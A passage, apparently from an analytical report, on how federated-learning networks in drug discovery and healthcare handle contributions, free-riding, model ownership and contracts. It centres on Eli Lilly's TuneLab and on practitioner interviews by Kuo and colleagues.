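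Because Lilly starts with a finished model, a company can benefit from joining even if it expects the other partners to contribute very little. Accuracy shaping provides this safeguard only if the platform commits some data of its own.

However, a minimum number of results is a crude measure of a contribution. The tests listed in Revvity Signals' *Addendum #3* (2026) include whether a molecule dissolves at three levels of acidity and two concentrations. If each of these six answers counts as a separate result, a company can reach 1,000 results with 167 molecules. Many of the answers would be redundant, because a molecule that dissolves at the higher concentration will also dissolve at the lower one.

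Companies can also choose which molecules to include. A start-up's most promising molecule may be its main asset, so the company might contribute results from abandoned projects and keep those from current ones to itself. Revvity Signals recommended fresh data in April, but by July it accepted both fresh and older data. BioCentury (2026) describes this as a general uncertainty about federated networks, since the technology has reduced the risks of taking part but companies may still hesitate to contribute their most valuable data because others would benefit.

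A single company's update can reveal whether a given molecule was in its training data, as MELLODDY's researchers found. Revvity Signals' claim that nobody else, including Lilly, can learn about a company's training data because the federation partner sends back only updated models is therefore too strong. Revvity Signals says that companies encrypt their updates for sending, but it does not mention secure aggregation or differential privacy. Companies therefore have to trust the federation partner, which Lilly chose.

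A company could also join and contribute nothing, since it gets access before it has trained on any data. Suppose a year's access is worth 3 to a company and contributing a year's data costs it 1. If Lilly expels companies that have contributed nothing after a year, a free-rider gains 3 before it is expelled. A company that contributes gains 2 a year, so after two years it has gained 4. The threat of expulsion therefore deters free-riding by companies that expect to need the models for at least two years, but not by one that needs them only for a short project.

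Revvity Signals' cloud software, where training takes place, could check that each company meets the minimum by counting its records without showing them to Lilly, but Revvity Signals describes no such check. Even an accurate count would not show whether the results were real. The protocols only describe how a company says it runs its tests, so the company could still invent the numbers.

### Unequal bargaining positions

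Each partner needs Lilly far more than Lilly needs any one partner. The accuracy formula of Karimireddy and colleagues illustrates the difference. Suppose Lilly has a million results, a partner has 1,000, and the other settings are the same as in the earlier examples. The partner could reach an accuracy of 0.887 alone, while Lilly's model has an accuracy of 0.948, so access is worth 6 percentage points to the partner. If 75 partners contribute 1,000 results each, the accuracy of Lilly's model rises by only 0.007 percentage points, so losing one of them would make almost no difference to Lilly.

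These numbers, which show Lilly gaining almost nothing in exchange for its models, assume that all results are equally useful. But Lilly mainly wants data that differ from its own. Tamarind Bio says the partners' data are meant to make the models "more generalizable", meaning that they work on a wider range of molecules. Suppose Lilly has only 100 results for some unusual type of molecule, and a partner contributes 1,000 more. By the same formula, accuracy on that type rises from 0.75 to 0.89. That partner could reasonably ask for better terms than the others, if it knew how little data Lilly had.

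Lilly also gains relationships with companies whose drugs it may want to license or buy. TuneLab belongs to a division that invests in start-ups and rents them laboratory space, and the division's head, Nisha Nanda, told BioPharma Dive that it aims to be "the partner of choice". Buntz notes that Superluminal Medicines, one of the first TuneLab partners, signed a separate drug-discovery deal with Lilly a month before the launch, worth up to $1.3 billion. This may explain why Lilly is willing to help companies that could become rivals. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, a large firm loses by sharing with a small, close competitor, but a start-up that hopes to sell its drug to a large company is as much a supplier as a competitor.

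Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* warns that the platform may tie small companies more closely to Lilly over time. A start-up that has adapted its tests to suit Lilly's models and built them into its daily software would find it hard to leave and would be in a weak position if Lilly raised the minimum. Large companies have more alternatives. According to AWS, AbbVie, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and UCB use Rhino's platform for their own consortium, FAITE.

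Some partners can negotiate a different role. Insitro, which specialises in machine learning for drug discovery, is building new models from Lilly's data. Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised insitro, reports that insitro, Lilly and both companies' partners will be able to use the models. Insitro is contributing expertise that Lilly would find harder to replace than another 1,000 test results.

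### Who owns the improved models

Drug Discovery News reports that access comes with "no intellectual property requirements", which suggests that Lilly does not claim rights to the molecules its partners discover. The phrase does not specify who owns a joint model that the partners have helped to improve, and neither does Lilly's announcement or Revvity Signals' description of the programme. Ownership presumably depends on the agreement that each company signs.

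In *Forces of Law 2026* (2026), the firm Goodwin asks who owns improvements made under a federated deal, and what rights a partner keeps if its data have traceably shaped the model. Tracing would be difficult with 75 partners and an averaged model. A partner that left TuneLab could delete its own records but could not remove its influence from the joint model. Unless the partner's agreement says otherwise, Lilly and the remaining partners would keep benefiting from its data after it lost access.

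### What a partner can find out about its own data

A partner can easily check whether access is worthwhile by running Lilly's model on molecules it has already tested and comparing the predictions with the results. If the predictions are poor, Lilly probably has few similar molecules, so the partner's data may be valuable to Lilly. But poor predictions could also mean that the partner runs its tests differently or that its results are unreliable.

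After a round of training, the partner can learn a little more by comparing models. Suppose Lilly's original model classifies 70% of the partner's new molecules correctly, a version retrained on the partner's own data gets 76%, and the next joint model gets 74%. The partner's data are worth 6 points to it, and it would do best to keep using its own version, if the software allows this. It cannot tell how much of the joint model's 4-point improvement came from its data, because other partners contributed too and Lilly may have changed the model.

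A leave-one-out score would measure how much one company's participation helps the others, but only the federation partner could calculate it, and it would need the other companies to help with testing. The published terms include no contribution scores. A company with unusually useful data therefore has no evidence to support a request to Lilly for more tokens or a lower minimum.

### Have the partners' data improved the models?

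Lilly and its technology partners do not appear to have published any figures showing that partners' data have improved the models. Lilly promised "continuous improvement" at the launch. Revvity Signals states in *TuneLab™ at Revvity* that the models become more accurate as members contribute, and NVIDIA makes a similar claim, but neither gives a measurement. According to Drug Discovery News, Lilly estimated that more than 90% of participants would benefit from the models. That forecast was about access to models Lilly already had, so it could come true even if federated training did not improve them.

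Four comparisons would settle the matter, provided that the test molecules were new to all the models:

| Models to compare | Test molecules | Question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lilly's original model and the joint model | Lilly's | Does Lilly gain from the exchange? |
| Lilly's original model and the joint model | Each partner's | Do partners gain more than access to the original? |
| The joint model and one retrained only on the partner's own data | Each partner's | Do other partners' data help? |
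| The joint model and one updated only with Lilly's new data | Both | Did the improvement come from partners' data? |

The last comparison would serve the same purpose as the control model in the OpenFold3 project, because Lilly keeps producing its own data, which alone could improve the models.

The figures should also be separate for each partner. NVIDIA has published figures like this for a demonstration in which three sites trained a model to predict where in a cell a protein is found. It reports that training together instead of alone raised accuracy from 78.2% to 81.8% at the first site, from 78.9% to 81.3% at the second and from 79.2% to 82.1% at the third. Lilly could publish the same kind of figures for TuneLab without naming the partners, much as MELLODDY's companies shared their test scores anonymously.

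## What practitioners say about contracts and fairness

None of the drug-company projects described so far has published a score for each member's contribution. Kuo and colleagues found that this is normal. They interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning between organisations, and report that neither the participants nor the software suppliers actively consider formulas for measuring and rewarding contributions. Instead, organisations sign contracts with partners of about their own size and let one trusted party run the project.

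### The interviews

The interviews took place by video call between May and September 2025 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Ten of the 21 interviewees worked for platforms, which supply software and often organise the projects, and seven were researchers. Only four came from organisations that hold data and would have to decide whether to join. One of those four, who works in finance, said "externally, we've not done it" about matching data formats with other organisations. Eleven interviewees discussed systems already in use, and the rest knew only the earlier stages.

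Kuo and colleagues compared their interviews with the abstracts of the 200 most cited papers on cross-silo federated learning. The abstracts mostly covered technical problems, such as reducing communication and coping with differences between participants' data. Few interviewees saw communication as a major challenge. They talked more about legal requirements, the need for a platform to organise things, and how few organisations understand federated learning.

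The method probably exaggerates the contrast. In each of six areas, the researchers picked the topic most common in the papers and the one most common in the interviews, which favours topics where the two differ. They also asked interviewees directly about barriers to adoption, whereas an abstract describes the problem its paper solves. Even so, it seems safe to conclude that most hospitals are not waiting for faster communication before adopting federated learning.

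### Equal shares instead of scores

When interviewees raised fairness, they usually meant the amount of data. Participants worried that those with the least or the worst data gain the most from a joint model.

Practitioners usually handle fairness with a simple rule that everyone contributes a roughly equal amount and gets the same model. In the one real project where anyone estimated contributions, academic researchers did so on a system separate from the participants' network. One platform developer thought that members should first ask what each stands to gain, and only then whether they need to "balance it in such a granular fashion".

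Another platform developer said that its federations did not use privacy-enhancing technologies because the collaborations did not require them. Without secure aggregation, a coordinator could probably see individual updates and calculate Shapley values, if the members wanted them.

In the model of Karimireddy and colleagues, ten equal participants did best by collecting 1,000 data points each. A contract can require this, but each participant would gain by breaking it. If one contributes nothing while the other nine follow the contract, the joint model's accuracy falls only from 0.930 to 0.929. The participant that contributes nothing saves 0.010 in costs, so its utility rises from 0.920 to 0.929.

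Requiring equal shares of data also keeps out organisations whose data the others could use. Four interviewees said they needed data from more varied populations. A rule based on quantity would exclude a small hospital even if the model lacked data on patients like its own.

### How a contract deters free-riding

Every interviewee described projects run under legal contracts between organisations with an established relationship. The contracts cover how training works, what data each side should provide, who may use the model and what happens to a party that breaks the terms. Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025) write in *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* that the contracts must also settle who owns the joint model, which the parties typically treat as joint property. Ellrott and colleagues advise agreeing in advance which rights and duties survive when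 a member leaves.

A contract can make contributing a duty rather than a choice. If it requires only that each hospital provide data, a hospital that uses 100 of its 1,000 records has complied. That hospital would be in breach if the contract required it to include every patient treated for a certain tumour since 2015. An independent auditor could then compare the training logs with the hospital's billing records without revealing any patient records to the other members. Ellrott and colleagues recommend audit trails, as do Malpetti and colleagues, but mainly to track access, system activity and model versions. An audit trail can record which data went into training, but someone still has to check whether any records were left out.

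The penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed the gain from cheating. In the example of ten participants, a participant gains 0.009 by breaking the agreement. If an audit would catch only one cheat in ten, the penalty must exceed 0.09, about nine times the cost of collecting the data.

Losing future projects can be a heavier penalty than a fine. In the earlier example of two hospitals, one that leaves the work to the other gains 2 instead of 1. If the other hospital finds out and refuses to work with it again, the cheat loses 1 on every later project, so the prospect of two more projects is enough to deter it from cheating. If the other hospital would find out only one time in five, there must be more than five later projects to deter it. A hospital can also lose other partners if they hear that it broke a promise.

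All of these deterrents depend on somebody discovering the breach. Kuo and colleagues note that contracts add no defence against attacks, but give participants a legal means of retaliation. Retaliating requires evidence, and a participant cannot look at its partner's records. The joint model's accuracy won't help either if it barely changes when one member withholds data. Promises about data quality are even harder to enforce. If a drug company promised its best measurements, a court would struggle to decide which ones those were. Contracts are better suited to breaches that leave evidence, such as passing the model to an outsider or failing to provide computers.

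### The trusted coordinator

A single trusted party coordinated the work in all the deployed systems that Kuo and colleagues learned about. This was usually the participant leading the consortium, though platforms sometimes shared the job.

Using an outside coordinator reduces the number of contracts to negotiate. Ten organisations that each sign with a coordinator need ten contracts, whereas separate contracts between every pair would take 45. This matters because ethics reviews and data use agreements between hospitals often take 6 to 12 months, according to *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* (2025). A coordinator also spares rivals from dealing with one another. One interviewee recalled that outside organisations "really didn't want to have to talk to other clients", meaning the other participants.

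A coordinator could also audit members and hear complaints in confidence. But if the coordinator is a participant, it would be inspecting its competitors and would have little reason to report its own shortcomings.

Larger consortia have an "inner circle" that makes the decisions, typically the organisations with the most technical skill or the largest investment. The others, as one platform employee put it, "are just happy to participate because they see the benefits". A place in the inner circle may work as an informal reward, since its members can steer the model towards their own patients, but organisations earn it more through expertise and money than through the data they contribute.

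### Joining and leaving

Fair terms don't help if an organisation doesn't want the model. One researcher said a finance project failed because the researchers had become keener on the product than the company was. A platform manager saw little point in approaching a hospital about federated learning unless people there were already interested. Participants in one research programme were easy to persuade because they received compensation. Another researcher suggested that two small competitors might join forces against a larger one.

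Practitioners also suggested that a convenient interface might persuade decision-makers better than a sophisticated fairness algorithm. That is a problem for mechanisms like FACT, which work only if participants understand why honest reporting benefits them. A hospital manager who has to approve a fee, a penalty and a contest may well prefer equal shares.

Three interviewees stressed that organisations should be able to leave and take their contribution with them. This is possible if participants train separately and combine their models only once. In the earlier example of federated averaging, hospital A's update of +0.4 and hospital B's of +0.8 gave an average of +0.5, because B had a quarter of the records. If B leaves, the coordinator can remove its share:

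$$\frac{0.5 - 0.25 \times 0.8}{0.75} = 0.4,$$

which is A's own update. After a second round this no longer works, because A has computed its new update from a model that B had already changed. Combining models only once can make the joint model less accurate when participants' data differ, because of client drift, so the guarantee has a price.

An opt-out would also strengthen the position of small contributors. A biotech company in TuneLab could threaten to withdraw its influence on the joint model, although the threat would be weaker if the other members could keep using copies they already had.

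### Reports from other projects

Few federations get far enough to need an exit clause. *Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 772 papers and found that only 25, or 3.2%, described real deployments. It attributes the gap more to infrastructure and organisation than to algorithms. Some teams stall because they don't know where to begin, according to *Development and Design of FLKit* (2026), which presents a guide for newcomers. Research offers them limited help with governance. A review of 39 studies, summarised in University of Queensland's *New research reveals critical governance gaps in healthcare's AI revolution* (2025), included only seven that dealt specifically with governing federated learning in healthcare.

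Peltonen and Chomutare give the most detailed account in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (2026). They took part in a network that ran from 2022 to 2025 and linked nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. Firewall settings alone took weeks, and a common model and code of conduct took months. They concluded that most of the budget should go to coordination, governance and helping lawyers, clinicians and computer scientists understand one another. They also describe the ownership of jointly trained models as unresolved.

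Peltonen and Chomutare propose three tiers of partner in place of the ideal of equal partners making equal contributions, which they reject because only rich institutions could meet it. Full partners take part in everything, contributing partners take on selected tasks, and specialist partners supply one thing, such as a dataset. This would let unequal partners work together without anybody scoring them, but they do not specify what each tier should receive.

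Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilots to Production*, draw lessons from five American and Canadian projects. They report that agreements and approvals often hold up projects in regulated fields, and that sharing depends on "social capital rather than policy". The second point rests on one practitioner's short conference talk, which is thin evidence. In one of the projects, three American nuclear weapons laboratories train language models on their combined proprietary data, but all three work for the same government agency and have little reason to free-ride on one another.

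The Cancer AI Alliance began with personal ties. Jeff Leek, one of its leaders, recalled in Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer centers, Big Tech unite in AI push honored by Time* that he called friends who were data chiefs at other cancer centres. Fred Hutch reported that the four centres were testing eight projects in March 2026, after a year of building the platform. Other centres have asked to join. Personal ties are a poor basis for admitting centres that the existing members don't know, so growing networks need written rules. The NCI, the American government's cancer research institute, has been working with the sites in another federated network on a member agreement and a transactional agreement, partly because it expects more groups to join.

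Public money still plays a large part. Canada is backing 14 federated health-data projects with 55 partners, or about four per project if each partner belongs to only one, according to ICT&health's *Canada builds national health data network for AI*.

### Unnecessary or unavailable?

Practitioners may ignore formal incentive mechanisms because trusted partners don't need them. Organisations of similar size can agree on equal shares, often already have the data, and expect to work together again. On this view, theorists have been solving a problem that arises instead in systems like Gauntlet, where anonymous strangers train a model together for money.

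Networks may also stay small because no workable mechanism exists. If a large hospital and a small one cannot agree on fair terms, their project never starts, so there are no participants to interview about what it lacked. Kuo and colleagues lean towards this explanation, arguing that incentives restrict the diversity of networks. Four of their interviewees were interested in a marketplace that would connect data owners. It could set standards for valuing data and let owners control their prices.

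The interviews cannot settle this question because nearly everyone interviewed was already working on federated learning, so an organisation that refused to join over unfair terms would not be in the sample. The study also has a mainly American perspective and covers mostly healthcare and finance. Platform employees, who make up nearly half the sample, have a commercial interest in the view that projects need more coordination.

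Both explanations are probably partly true, but a better formula alone would not make networks much larger. Months of contract negotiations would still limit their growth, and most of the mechanisms described earlier depend on honest reports, individual updates or a shared test set. A formula should become more necessary as networks admit organisations whose contributions and rewards differ.

Fenoglio, Nieroda and colleagues (2026), in *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration*, built software that lets a new hospital contribute updates without gaining the right to use the joint model. In a simulation with images of bowel tissue, adding a third hospital on these terms raised the average share of cancer-related images that the model recognised from 50% to 67%. The software checks each request in about a thousandth of a second, but it does not determine what the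 hospital should receive for improving a model it may not use. The members would have to negotiate that or find a way to measure what the hospital's data were worth.
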